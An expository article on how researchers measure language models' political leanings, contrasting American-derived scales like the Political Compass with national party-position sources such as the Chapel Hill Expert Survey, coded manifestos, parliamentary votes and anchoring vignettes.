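# Measuring the ideology of language models against national party systems

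## American scales and national party systems

Measuring a language model's ideology against a national party system means placing the model's answers among the parties of one country, for example between Germany's Christian Democrats and its Greens. A party system is the set of parties competing in a country and the issues that divide them. People all over the world ask political questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are built on language models, but researchers have mostly measured the answers on scales taken from American politics or on tests that apply one scale to every country. A Polish or Brazilian reader can learn little from such a score without knowing where their own country's parties would fall on the same scale.

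### What a measured placement is

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. The result, a base model, follows instructions poorly and is seldom released to the public. They then train it further on example answers and on feedback from people or other AI systems, until it can hold a conversation. Political leanings in the output can come from either stage. To place a model politically, a researcher asks it political questions, turns the answers into numbers by a fixed rule, and uses them to find the model's position on a scale, called a measured placement.

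Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define a model's ideology by its behaviour rather than by any belief, as a relatively stable pattern of positions that the model expresses under repeated questioning. Political scientists similarly infer legislators' ideology from their votes, because they cannot observe their convictions. Unlike models, however, most people feel some discomfort when they contradict themselves, and politicians face consequences for doing so in public. A model's answers also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on any role the prompt assigns. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore attribute to each model a family of response patterns, one for each set of instructions, rather than a single hidden position.

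Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that prompt phrasing and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of text) significantly moved models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, while the standard settings for generating text had little effect. Two careful measurements of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, differed by almost three points on the questionnaire's economic axis, which runs from −10 to +10. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) put its English answers at −5.7, and *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) put it at −2.8. This gap does not show that the model's politics changed, because the two teams used different prompts and settings and perhaps different versions of the model.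 One team also applied a published scoring formula, while the other entered the answers on the official website.

### The American axes

The American axes, the liberal–conservative line and the Democrat–Republican contrast, measure ideology well enough inside the United States because two parties hold nearly all the seats and many disputed issues separate them in the same direction. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared the two parties' speeches in Congress and found that Democrats talked disproportionately about affordable care, gun violence and the minimum wage, and Republicans about balanced budgets, the southern border and religious freedom. A model that favours public health coverage, strict gun laws and a higher minimum wage therefore looks like a Democrat on all three issues.

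In Britain, the same three answers barely separate the two largest parties. Every Conservative government since 1948 has kept the tax-funded National Health Service. A Conservative government banned most handguns in 1997, after the school shooting at Dunblane, and the Labour government that replaced it extended the ban to nearly all the rest. Labour introduced the minimum wage in 1999 over Conservative opposition, but in 2016 a Conservative government raised it for workers aged 25 and over and renamed it the National Living Wage. Support for a legal minimum divided the two parties in the 1990s but not two decades later, so a placement should specify the date as well as the country.

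Some national parties also combine positions that American parties keep apart. The makers of the Political Compass questionnaire point out that France's National Front, though labelled far-right, has sometimes proposed economic policies to the left of the Socialist Party's. The Political Compass' *UK Parties 2024 General Election* (2024) describes the small Workers Party as combining conservative social values with solidly left-wing economics. On a single liberal–conservative scale, such a party averages out near the middle, beside parties that are moderate on every issue. Models can score near the middle for the same reason. When Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and American voters, they found that the models' apparent moderation was largely the net result of strongly partisan answers on separate topics cancelling out.

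American assumptions can also enter through a model's answers. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters and then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. They did not tell it the user's country, yet its replies dealt mostly with American views, and its recommendations included going to church.

### Where the common tests put their zero

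A scale that sorts answers into left and right needs a zero, and somebody has to choose it.

The Political Compass, which is often used to test language models, is not simply an American instrument. My Democracy School's *The Political Compass* (2022) credits it to a political journalist and a professor of social history in the United Kingdom. Its makers launched it in 2001 because they thought a single left–right scale was suited only to economics. They name as forerunners Wilhelm Reich, Hans Eysenck and Theodor Adorno, who were all born in Europe and studied the authoritarian personality. The Political Compass site describes the test as "applicable to all democracies".

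The test consists of 62 statements. For each one the respondent chooses among strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no middle option. In the scoring that Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe, 18 statements count towards an economic axis, 43 towards a social axis, and one towards neither. Every possible answer carries a weight, and two formulas turn the summed weights into coordinates:

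economic score = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one. The origin, where both formulas equal zero, is at an economic sum of about −3 and a social sum of about −47. The weights and the two constants determine this centre. The calculation uses no voter surveys or party lists, so election results don't move the centre.

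The makers think the fixed centre is an advantage, with some reason. If the centre followed the parties, a whole country could drift rightwards without any party's score changing. But with a fixed centre, a country's main parties can all fall on the same side. The Political Compass' *The US Presidential Election 2024* (2024) calls that year's Democratic ticket centrist, yet places it to the right of many European conservative parties. According to Tax Research UK's *The English parties are both right wing and autoritarian* (2024), the Political Compass' British chart of the same year puts all the leading English parties except the Greens on the authoritarian right. But when the polling company YouGov asked British voters to place the parties on a left–right scale, with negative numbers for the left, they put Labour at −36, the Liberal Democrats at −23 and the Conservatives at +51.

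A model whose economic score is slightly left of zero is to the left of both Labour and the Conservatives on the makers' chart. Voters place Labour well to the left, so on their scale a slightly left-wing model might be to Labour's right. Both descriptions can be correct because the two scales have unrelated zero points. The chart is not a neutral standard either, because its makers place parties by their own reading of speeches, manifestos and voting records.

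Rozado built a second kind of test out of the language of Congress. For each party he compiled 1,000 two-word terms that its members used much more than their opponents did. He then had models write thousands of policy recommendations, on subjects such as Medicare, states' rights and the Second Amendment, along with commentary on public figures, and compared how often the partisan terms appeared. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two frequency distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. In outline:

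score = divergence from Democratic speech − divergence from Republican speech

A score of zero means that a text is equally distant from the two American parties, and a negative score means that it is closer to the Democrats. Every conversational model in the study scored below zero. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and found a correlation of 0.80 with AllSides' left-to-right ratings of those outlets. This is good evidence that the method measures American partisanship, but it is not evidence that the method works for other countries. Democrats favour terms such as "health insurance" and "unemployment benefits", so a plain factual account of German public health insurance, which Bismarck introduced, would move a text towards the Democratic side. Rozado wonders whether the Democrats' terms are simply more common in everyday English.

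The third method scores tone. Rozado asked models to write about 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, justices, journalists and some leaders of other Western countries, and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, mark each text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). Conversational models wrote more warmly about figures left of centre. Zero marks a neutral tone in a single text, but balance between left and right means equal average warmth towards each side, which depends on who is on the list. Replacing a few senators with disgraced ones would shift the balance even if the model stayed the same. A list made up mainly of Americans also cannot be used to measure how a model treats the Dutch Christian Democrats.

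Rozado standardised these results and two other measures (a left-or-right labelling of the policy recommendations and a set of three political questionnaires), then averaged them. Standardising sets zero at the sample average, so a model's combined score depends on which other models were in the study. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report. Rozado states in it that he worked from a mostly American standpoint and that the results may not apply elsewhere.

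### First measurements in other countries

One way to avoid the problem of the zero is to compare a model's answers directly with those of party supporters. In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) had ChatGPT imitate the supporters. They gave it the Political Compass statements 100 times without a role, and another 100 times in each of several roles, such as an average Democrat or an average Republican. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, dates the research to spring 2023 and the model to version 3.5. Across the statements, ChatGPT's average default answers correlated at 0.96 with those of the imitation Democrat and at −0.12 with those of the imitation Republican. The correlation was 0.97 with an imitation Lula supporter in Brazil and 0.98 with an imitation Labour supporter in Britain, and clearly negative with imitation supporters of Bolsonaro and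 the Conservatives. They concluded that ChatGPT had a systematic bias towards the Democrats, Lula and Labour.

The design does avoid relying on the Political Compass's origin, because it compares answers statement by statement. But it relies instead on ChatGPT's own picture of a party supporter, without using data from Brazilian voters or British manifestos. If ChatGPT imagines supporters of left-leaning parties abroad, such as Labour, as American Democrats, the three high correlations are the same result repeated. When ChatGPT answered as a member of the military, its answers matched its imitation Democrat better than its imitation Republican, though the American military leans Republican. Motoki and colleagues read this as further evidence of bias, but it is at least as good evidence that the imitations are unreliable. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also object that all the prompts were in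 English, including those used to draw conclusions about Brazil and Britain. This matters much more for Brazil than for Britain, since scores on this test can shift with the language of the questions. Both countries also have more than two parties, and the design leaves the others out.

Rozado had already tried to leave the American frame before publishing the American report. In the study that Rozado, in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, summarises, 24 models wrote free-form answers instead of ticking boxes. Each produced 30 policy recommendations on each of 20 topics for the European Union, 14,400 in all, and GPT-4o-mini labelled their leaning. More than 80% of the conversational models' recommendations came out as left-leaning, and a repetition for the United Kingdom gave nearly the same figure. The models also wrote about the national leaders who held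 office between 2000 and 2022 in Europe's 15 most populous countries, about the six largest parties in each, and about ideologies by name. Rozado took the left and right labels for leaders and parties from Wikipedia. Average tone, on the scale from −1 to +1, was as follows for the conversational models:

| Subject of the text | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders | +0.48 | +0.36 |
| Political parties | +0.71 | +0.15 |
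| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 |
| Extreme ideologies | +0.06 | −0.77 |

Base models showed the same tilt towards left-wing parties much more faintly, at +0.09 against −0.04.

The first two rows show that the models were nearly even-handed towards leaders, with large differences between countries and no consistent pattern. The gap was more than four times as wide for parties. One likely reason is that people who have led a national government come mostly from mainstream parties, while the six largest parties in a European country often include one from the radical right, and the last row shows that the models write coldly about the far right. An average over "right-wing parties" that mixes Christian Democrats with the radical right cannot show whether the models are cool towards both or only one, which is mainly what a German or Dutch reader would want to know.

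The 80% figure has a different weakness, which is that GPT-4o-mini decided what counted as left-leaning by a standard not tied to any particular country. Rozado's examples of left-of-centre advice include progressive taxation and higher minimum wages, but centre-right governments in Germany, France and Britain have kept progressive income taxes for generations. Other examples, such as rent control and higher immigration, do divide European parties, so the tilt is probably real, but its size depends on the standard used. The European Union also has no single party system to check the figure against.

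### What the second axis measures

Most of these tests at least separate economic from social questions when they use a questionnaire, and the Political Compass owes much of its appeal to that separation. But its social axis may not measure authoritarianism in models. Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models the Political Compass, 8 Values, and SapplyValues ten times each. SapplyValues scores attitudes to state authority separately from cultural progressivism. If the Political Compass's social axis measured authoritarianism, its scores should rise and fall with the SapplyValues authority scores, but the correlation across the 26 models was 0.05. The correlation with cultural progressivism was −0.64, meaning that models that scored as more libertarian on the Political Compass tended to score as more culturally progressive on SapplyValues. They conclude that the Political Compass, applied to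 models, mixes up social conservatism with authoritarianism.

The sample has only 26 models, several of them closely related. At that size, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with anything from about −0.34 to 0.43, so some link with authority remains possible. The average scores in the paper's appendix show the disagreement between the tests more clearly than the correlations do. The Political Compass puts 25 of the 26 models on the libertarian left, while SapplyValues puts 21 on the authoritarian side of its authority axis, though most of those scores are near zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores −6.1 on the Political Compass's social axis and +1.7 on SapplyValues' authority axis. The tests can also disagree on economics, as with xAI's Grok 4, which is just left of centre on the Political Compass and right of centre on SapplyValues.

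Combining these issues in one score can make comparisons with national parties misleading. A voter may want strict policing and a strong central government but accept abortion and same-sex marriage, and some countries have parties with the same views. A test that adds the two sets of issues together would give a model with those views a middling social score, and would do the same for a model with the opposite views on both. In *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, Otjes and Louwerse (2014) found a related problem with online questionnaires that match voters to parties. The questionnaires they studied used the same two-dimensional map in established democracies and semi-authoritarian states, and the map failed to accommodate significant differences between party systems.

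Placing a model in a particular country's politics therefore requires choosing which parties will serve as reference points and which source to use for their positions. It also requires choosing the dimensions that country's politics needs, which may be neither a single dimension nor the Political Compass's two. Even then, it is unclear whether a model's score of 4 out of 10 in Sweden means the same thing as a 4 out of 10 in Mexico.

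## How political scientists place parties on a scale

A party's leaders may exaggerate, soften or hide what they want, so researchers cannot observe its position directly. They estimate it by asking specialists, coding election manifestos, analysing votes in parliament, or using the answers that parties give to online questionnaires for voters. These sources can disagree about the same party, and any error in its estimated position also affects the placement of language models measured against it.

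### Expert surveys

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) is the longest-running expert survey of party positions in Europe. Its organisers ask political scientists to score the parties of the country they study. *Reliability and Validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill Expert Surveys* (Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues, 2010) lists six core questions. Three cover the party leadership's position on European integration, how much the issue matters to the party, and how divided the party is over it. The other three cover the party's position on a general left–right scale, an economic left–right scale, and a socio-cultural scale called GAL–TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The ideological scales go from 0 to 10, and the questionnaire describes their ends in words. For example, parties on the economic left want government to play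 an active part in the economy, while parties on the economic right want lower taxes, less regulation and a leaner welfare state. CHES publishes the average of the experts' scores as the party's position.

*The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest wave, from October to December 2024. In that wave, 609 experts, about 20 per country, scored 279 parties in 31 countries. The 2019 wave had 421 experts for 32 countries (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020, *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey*). The 2024 questionnaire has two new 0–10 questions, on whether executive leaders should face constraints and whether judges should be independent of the government.

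Earlier waves relied on far fewer experts. In 2006 an average of 8.3 experts answered the core questions, and Latvia had only four, the minimum for inclusion. The standard deviation of the experts' scores for a party averaged about one point on the general left–right scale and 1.4 points on GAL–TAN. With eight experts, a standard deviation of one point gives the average score a standard error of about 0.35, so a gap of a few tenths between a model and a party means little. One expert who read the scale backwards and gave a party 2 instead of 8 would lower the average of eight experts' scores by 0.75. Such errors seem to be rare or to have little effect, because when Hooghe and colleagues recalculated the averages with a method that gives outliers less weight, the results correlated with the simple averages at 0.97 or higher.

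Experts agree most about large parties, extreme parties and parties in Western Europe, and least on questions that require inside knowledge. In 2002 the organisers asked experts which of eight European issues each party was internally divided on, but dropped the question because the answers were unreliable.

An expert scoring a party can take everything into account, including its speeches, votes, manifestos, and what it did last time it governed. But this freedom makes the scores hard to interpret. *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties* (2023) points out that experts generally get no instructions on which policies correspond to which point on the scale. A 4 from a Swedish expert may therefore stand for different policies than a 4 from a Hungarian expert. Researchers study this problem with anchoring vignettes, which are descriptions of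 invented parties that experts in every country score.

### Coded manifestos

The Manifesto Project, which began as the Manifesto Research Group and later became the Comparative Manifesto Project, works from what parties publish before elections. A trained coder splits a manifesto into quasi-sentences, each making one policy statement, and assigns each to one of 56 categories, such as "welfare state expansion" or "protectionism: negative". The project has coded more than 5,000 manifestos in this way. Its left–right score, usually called Rile, uses 13 categories that count as right and 13 that count as left:

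Rile = 100 × (R − L) / N

R and L are the numbers of right and left quasi-sentences, and N is the total number of quasi-sentences, including those in neither group. The score can range from −100 to +100, but most manifestos fall between −50 and +50.

Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, object to dividing by N, the total number of sentences. A manifesto with 100 right sentences, no left ones and 100 others scores +50. If the party adds 50 sentences on subjects in neither group, its score falls to +40, although its views have not changed. This matters a great deal for Green parties because "environmental protection" is not among the 26 left and right categories, so the more they write about it, the closer their scores move to the centre.

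Lowe and colleagues propose a score that depends only on the ratio of right to left sentences:

log-ratio score = log((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5))

Adding a half to each count keeps the formula defined when a manifesto has no sentences on one side. The logarithm makes each further sentence count for less, as it would for a reader. One more sentence against European integration would hardly register if a party already had 50 in favour and 20 against, but it might look like a change of policy if the party had 10 and 4.

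The two formulas can put parties in opposite orders. Take two invented manifestos of 200 quasi-sentences each:

| Manifesto | Right | Left | Other | Rile | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 60 | 20 | 120 | +20 | 1.08 |
| Party B | 30 | 5 | 165 | +12.5 | 1.71 |

Party A is further right on Rile because it writes more about the disputed subjects. Party B is further right on the log-ratio because it takes the right-wing side six times out of seven when it writes about them. The choice between the formulas depends on how one thinks parties compete. The Manifesto Project's founders held that parties seldom contradict each other openly and instead stress the issues on which voters trust them. On that view, Party B's writing less about the disputed subjects is a sign of moderation. Lowe and colleagues think that a party has a position on an issue regardless of how much space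 it gives the issue. Their view fits better with placing parties, or models, on a line.

Their formula has its own weakness with short texts. A manifesto with one right sentence and no left ones would score 1.10, slightly to the right of Party A, which has 60 right sentences. They therefore publish a confidence interval with every score. They also warn that zero on their scale does not mark the political centre, which depends on where the parties in that election stand.

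Both formulas require someone to decide in advance which categories are left and which are right. Rile counts sentences praising freedom and human rights as right and sentences praising democracy as left, which makes little sense for a party campaigning against an authoritarian government. *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content* (Däubler and Benoit, 2022) instead uses a statistical model to estimate how each category relates to left and right, with as few prior assumptions as possible.

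No formula can correct errors in the coding. When several trained coders applied the project's scheme to the same texts, their agreement was typically between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Votes and questionnaire answers

Votes in parliament record what politicians do, and a statistical model can estimate every member's position from who voted with whom. In the United States, these estimates are the standard measure of a legislator's ideology. The method works well there partly because American legislators can defy their party. Members of most parliaments rarely do, and Lowe and colleagues note that tight discipline makes it hard to tell a legislator's own views from the party line.

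The way a party votes may not reflect its policy. In the 2010 British election, the Liberal Democrats campaigned against university tuition fees. Seven months later, in coalition with the Conservatives, more of their MPs voted for raising the cap on fees to £9,000 than against it. Coalition partners support each other's bills as part of a bargain, so their votes make them look more alike than they are. Opposition parties may vote against a bill they find acceptable to embarrass the government, or against one they think doesn't go far enough. In July 1993 Labour, which wanted Britain to adopt the social chapter of the Maastricht Treaty, voted with Conservative rebels who wanted no treaty at all. A model fitted to that vote alone would place Labour beside the Eurosceptic right.

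Positions estimated from votes often separate government from opposition more clearly than left from right. Linking the votes to another source can reduce this problem. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) links the voting records of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties to their positions in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES).

Voting advice applications (VAAs), the questionnaires that match voters with parties, supply a fourth source. In Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, parties respond to 38 short statements with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". A model can answer the same statements, so researchers don't have to translate between a manifesto and a survey scale. But parties know that voters will see how closely their answers match the parties', which gives parties a reason to choose "neutral" on an unpopular policy. The organisers also pick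 statements that divide the parties in one election, so the answers are a poor guide to matters on which the parties agree. Some VAA teams have experts estimate the parties' answers instead. *An iterative expert survey approach for estimating parties' policy positions* (2015) describes a German case in which experts worked in repeated anonymous rounds to reduce their disagreements.

### How far the sources agree

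Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, compared expert scores with Manifesto Project codes for 235 manifestos in 21 languages, using log-ratio scales for each issue. They also had language models read and score the same manifestos. The correlations were:

| Issue | Manifesto codes and experts | Language models and experts |
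|---|---|---|
| European integration | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Immigration | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Social policy | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Taxes against spending | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Environment | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Decentralisation | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Another table in the same appendix gives somewhat lower figures for language models on the last two issues, 0.75 and 0.38. Benoit and colleagues estimated how high such correlations could reasonably go by randomly splitting the experts from an earlier survey into two groups, 1,000 times, and comparing the groups' averages. The averages correlated at around 0.90 on most issues.

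Two groups of experts therefore agree much more closely with each other than experts do with manifesto codes. On taxes and spending, the central economic dispute in many countries, a correlation of 0.57 means the codes account for only about a third of the variation in expert scores. Benoit and Laver (2007) had earlier compared the two sources' left-right placements in *Estimating party policy positions*. They found some agreement but many inconsistencies, both between countries and among parties within a country.

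Part of the gap comes from the manifestos. Nearly all the parties promised some decentralisation in them and almost none opposed it, while experts placed the same parties along the whole scale. Few parties would campaign on taking power away from the regions, so someone who knows their record can see differences that don't appear in their manifestos.

As a further check, *Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data* (Gessler and Hutter, 2026) compares manifestos with newspaper coverage of campaigns in 15 European countries. Party positions were largely similar in the two sources, except on democracy and corruption, but the weight parties gave to each issue differed.

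Researchers dispute which source to trust when estimates of a party's position differ. Ian Budge, one of the founders of the manifesto research, objected in 2000 that nobody knows what criteria experts use. An expert might be thinking of a party's leaders, its activists or its voters, and of its promises or its record in office, in the current year or over the past decade. A manifesto, by contrast, is a dated document that anyone can reread. In *Validating Party Policy Placements* (2001), Budge argued that manifesto estimates should serve as a standard for checking other codings of texts. Although the dispute is heated, few studies have tested the rival methods against each other, according to Ecker et al. (2021) in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert and party elite surveys diverge*.

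The CHES organisers answered part of the objection by changing the question, which now asks about the party leadership in a stated period, on a scale with described ends. For the rest they rely on validation studies, including those by Marks and Steenbergen in *Evaluating Expert Judgements*. Hooghe and colleagues summarise the results as showing that separate expert surveys converge, that experts' placements correlate highly with those by members of national parliaments and the European Parliament, and that experts' placements agree with those by voters and parliamentarians better than manifesto data do.

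The agreement with parliamentarians is the most persuasive of these results, because politicians know the parties from the inside. However, it does not show what criteria the experts use, and Hooghe and colleagues concede that a survey may record "a biased professional consensus". Experts, politicians and voters read much of the same press, so a party that has quietly changed its policies may keep its old reputation with all of them. Expert scores are still the better default for placing a model, because they depend less on how much a party writes about each subject. Manifestos are better for narrower questions, such as whether a model's answer on pensions matches what a party promised in a given year.

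### Coverage outside Europe

CHES researchers have extended their survey to Latin America, Israel, Australia and the United States. The Latin American survey of 2020 covers twelve countries, including Brazil and Mexico. India has no CHES survey, but two broader datasets cover it. V-Party, from the Varieties of Democracy project, covers elections from 1970 to 2019 in more than 170 countries. In Pippa Norris's Global Party Survey of 2019, 1,861 experts scored 1,043 parties in 163 countries.

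The Global Party Survey averages about 11 experts per country, fewer than the latest European wave, and small countries have fewer still. It uses 0–10 scales, as CHES mostly does, whereas V-Party's experts choose among labelled categories. A statistical model then converts their choices into scores, adjusting for differences in how strictly each expert judges. A researcher needs to convert one of the scores before placing one party's V-Party score and another party's CHES score on the same axis.

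The Manifesto Project's main dataset covers 67 countries, but its coverage outside Europe is thin. When Attia and Chudziak (2026) set out to test language models on Asian parties in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, they found only two non-Western Asian democracies, Japan and South Korea, with enough coded elections. In the Middle East and North Africa, many important political groups publish no manifesto or never contest a competitive election. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, argues that the usual benchmarks barely cover these groups. He also warns against filling gaps with middle scores, because a zero would record a party as moderate on a question that doesn't apply to it and pull the regional average towards a centre that no party occupies.

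### Language models as raters of parties

Language models can fill some of these gaps cheaply. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) gave models one sentence of a manifesto at a time, asked for its position on a policy scale, and averaged the answers. For 18 British manifestos, the best models' averages correlated above 0.90 with scores from political scientists who had coded the same sentences. The method also worked on 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages, but some models did better in some languages than others, which could distort comparisons between countries.

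Benoit and colleagues gave whole manifestos to three models. Each model wrote an English summary of 300 to 400 words for every issue, then scored all three models' summaries from 1 to 7. They did this with and without worked examples, so each party's position on an issue was the average of up to 18 scores. On four of the six issues, the averages matched the experts' scores about as well as two groups of experts match each other. This cost about $1,100, and they estimated that equivalent expert surveys would cost more than $500,000.

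Such results could be misleading if the models were trained on expert scores and reproduced them. Benoit and colleagues tested for this by deleting party names from the summaries, and the new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones. But the models that wrote the summaries were given the full manifestos, including party names, so prior knowledge could have influenced the summaries. The poor result on decentralisation is stronger evidence against recall, because a model reproducing expert scores would have done well on that issue too.

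Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, gave the model no text at all. They showed GPT-3.5 the names and countries of two European parties, asked which was more right-wing, and repeated this for every possible pair. They turned the choices into positions with a Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rate chess players from their wins and losses:

probability of choosing party i over party j = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(aᵢ) + exp(aⱼ))

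Here aᵢ is the estimated position of party i. Only the differences between positions matter, so the zero is arbitrary. The estimated positions had a correlation of 0.78 with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) for 2009, a somewhat lower one with voters' placements, and the lowest with manifesto scores. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's answers reflect a party's reputation more than its policies, and that the model and the experts may share biases.

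A model that ranks parties well may still place them badly. Attia and Chudziak asked seven models about eight Japanese and South Korean parties. When asked which of four parties stressed an issue most, the models were right 58% of the time, against 22% for the best fixed guess. When asked to rate how strongly a single party stressed an issue on a four-level scale, they were right only 22% of the time, while always choosing the lowest level would have been right 38% of the time. Most of the errors overstated the party's emphasis. *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs* (Benoit and Laver, 2026) also found emphasis much harder to score than position, so these results do not prove that models misplace parties on left and right. They still show that a high correlation is not enough, because placing a model between two parties requires the distances between parties as well as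 their order.

Agreement among models does not show that their placements are accurate. Gara had nine models from eight developers score parties in the Middle East and North Africa and found agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. He stresses that models trained on overlapping text can share errors that comparing them would not reveal. In an early trial, having one model score the same parties from cited documents changed its placements more than switching to a different model did.

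These limits become more serious when the parties' scores are used to measure a language model's ideology. Suppose one model rates both Germany's parties and the answers of a second model. If it places everything a point too far left, the comparison is still valid because parties and answers shift together. The comparison fails if the model rates parties partly by reputation but unsigned answers only by their wording. A second model that gave exactly the Greens' answers could then be placed to the right of the Greens. Researchers can test for this by removing the parties' names from their own answers and having the same model rate them. If reputation has no effect, each party should get the same score as it did under its own name.

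Motoki and colleagues' study had a stronger form of the problem, since ChatGPT supplied both the answers and the imitation party supporters. Using a rater from another developer helps only partly, because the two models have probably learned from much of the same text. Di Leo and colleagues add that published model scores may end up in the training data of later models, making those models appear to confirm the scores. Rovny and colleagues observe that researchers still check model-made party scores against CHES. Where human scores exist, researchers should continue to use them to place a model. Model-made scores are most useful for new parties and for years between surveys, once a researcher has checked the rater against experts on other parties in the same country.

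## Checking that a score means the same in two countries

A Swedish political scientist may consider a large welfare state ordinary while a Mexican one considers it ambitious, so the same score could stand for different policies in the two countries. This uncertainty also affects any placement of a language model among the parties of both countries, because it relies on the parties' scores. Political scientists can detect the problem and partly correct it with anchoring vignettes, which are descriptions of invented parties that experts in every country score.

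### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference in how groups understand or use the same question, so that equal answers mean different things. *The European Common Space*, by Bakker, Jolly and colleagues, recounts a well-known example from a survey by Gary King and others. People in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported considerably more say than the Mexicans, although the monitoring group Freedom House classed Mexico as partly free and China as not free. Respondents also read descriptions of several invented people and rated how much say each one had. When the researchers used these ratings to correct for differences in the two groups' standards, the order of the countries reversed.

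Party experts might differ in the same way, and the usual design of an expert survey would hide it. British experts place British parties and Greek experts place Greek ones, so the combined data look like this:

| | Labour | Conservatives | Syriza | New Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British expert | score | score | – | – |
| Greek expert | – | – | score | score |

If the Greek scores are on average a point lower than the British ones, Greek parties may be further left, or Greek experts may give lower numbers to the same policies. We can't tell which from these scores, because no party was scored by both groups of experts. Recruiting more Greek experts would make the Greek average more precise, but we still couldn't tell which explanation is right.

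Comparing scores across two countries requires a bridge, meaning something that respondents in both countries have scored. Some researchers have used party groups in the European Parliament, assuming that the national parties in a group hold similar positions. But Hungary's Fidesz sat in the same group as Germany's Christian Democrats until 2021, well after their policies had diverged. Using invented parties as the bridge avoids this problem, because the researcher decides what they stand for.

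### Three invented parties

CHES has included anchoring vignettes since its 2010 wave. de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, print the three economic ones from the recent surveys, each two sentences long:

- A redistributive party wants the state to redistribute wealth, protect jobs and regulate business, and would pay for social programmes with steeply progressive taxes.
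- A welfare-and-market party wants welfare policies within a market economy, with social investment in education and health to widen individual opportunity.
- A small-government party wants minimal regulation, low taxes and the privatisation of many government operations.

Experts score short descriptions of invented parties on the same 0–10 scale as the real parties. Because all the experts read the same descriptions, any systematic gap between the Danish and Chilean experts' scores comes from the experts, not the parties described.

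The method requires every expert to put the three vignette parties in the intended order, with the redistributive party furthest left and the small-government party furthest right. An expert who reverses them has probably misread the scale, so that expert's scores for real parties can't be trusted either. Of the 735 experts in the global study, De la Cerda and colleagues excluded 53 who skipped the vignettes, 8 who put them in the wrong order and 8 who scored too few parties, leaving 666.

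This rule could delete the clearest evidence that scores are not comparable. If experts in some country ordered the vignettes differently because they understood the economic left differently, the rule would remove their answers. Eight experts are too few to matter, but in the 2010 wave Greek experts on average gave two of the vignettes (worded differently then) the same score, and Bakker and colleagues removed Greece from their analysis. Their finding that the economic scale works across Europe therefore excludes Greece, the only country that failed the test.

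### Shift and stretch

The correction goes back to John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey, who in 1977 studied how American voters placed presidential candidates. Their method, Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, treats each placement as a distorted report of a true position:

y = α + βX + error

Here y is the score an expert gives a party, and X is the party's true position, which is the same for all experts. Each expert has their own shift α and stretch β. The expert places every party too far left if α is negative and too far right if it is positive. The expert exaggerates the distances between parties if β is above 1 and understates them if it is below 1. An expert with α = 0 and β = 1 reports true positions apart from random error.

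Leaving the error aside, the true position follows from the score:

X = (y − α) / β

Two hypothetical experts each give a party a score of 6. The first expert has α = −1 and β = 1, so that party's true position is (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. The second has α = 1 and β = 0.8, so the true position of the party they scored is (6 − 1) / 0.8 = 6.25. If the second expert gives another party a 2, that party's true position is (2 − 1) / 0.8 = 1.25. The second expert's two parties are five points apart, although their scores are four points apart.

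Readers of the original studies should follow the equation rather than the verbal labels. The 2023 draft of the global study at one point describes a negative α as placing parties too far right, and the published version sometimes uses "right-wing bias" to describe American experts placing parties too far left.

Researchers can estimate α and β from the vignettes. Suppose the true positions of the three invented parties are 2, 5 and 8. The second expert would see them at 2.6, 5 and 7.4, and a line relating these placements to the true positions has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 1. An expert who can give only whole numbers would record 3, 5 and 7. The estimated slope would then be 0.67 and the intercept 1.67, so a raw score of 6 would be corrected to 6.5 instead of 6.25. Three vignettes give only a rough estimate of how one expert uses the scale, which is one reason to look at averages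 over many experts.

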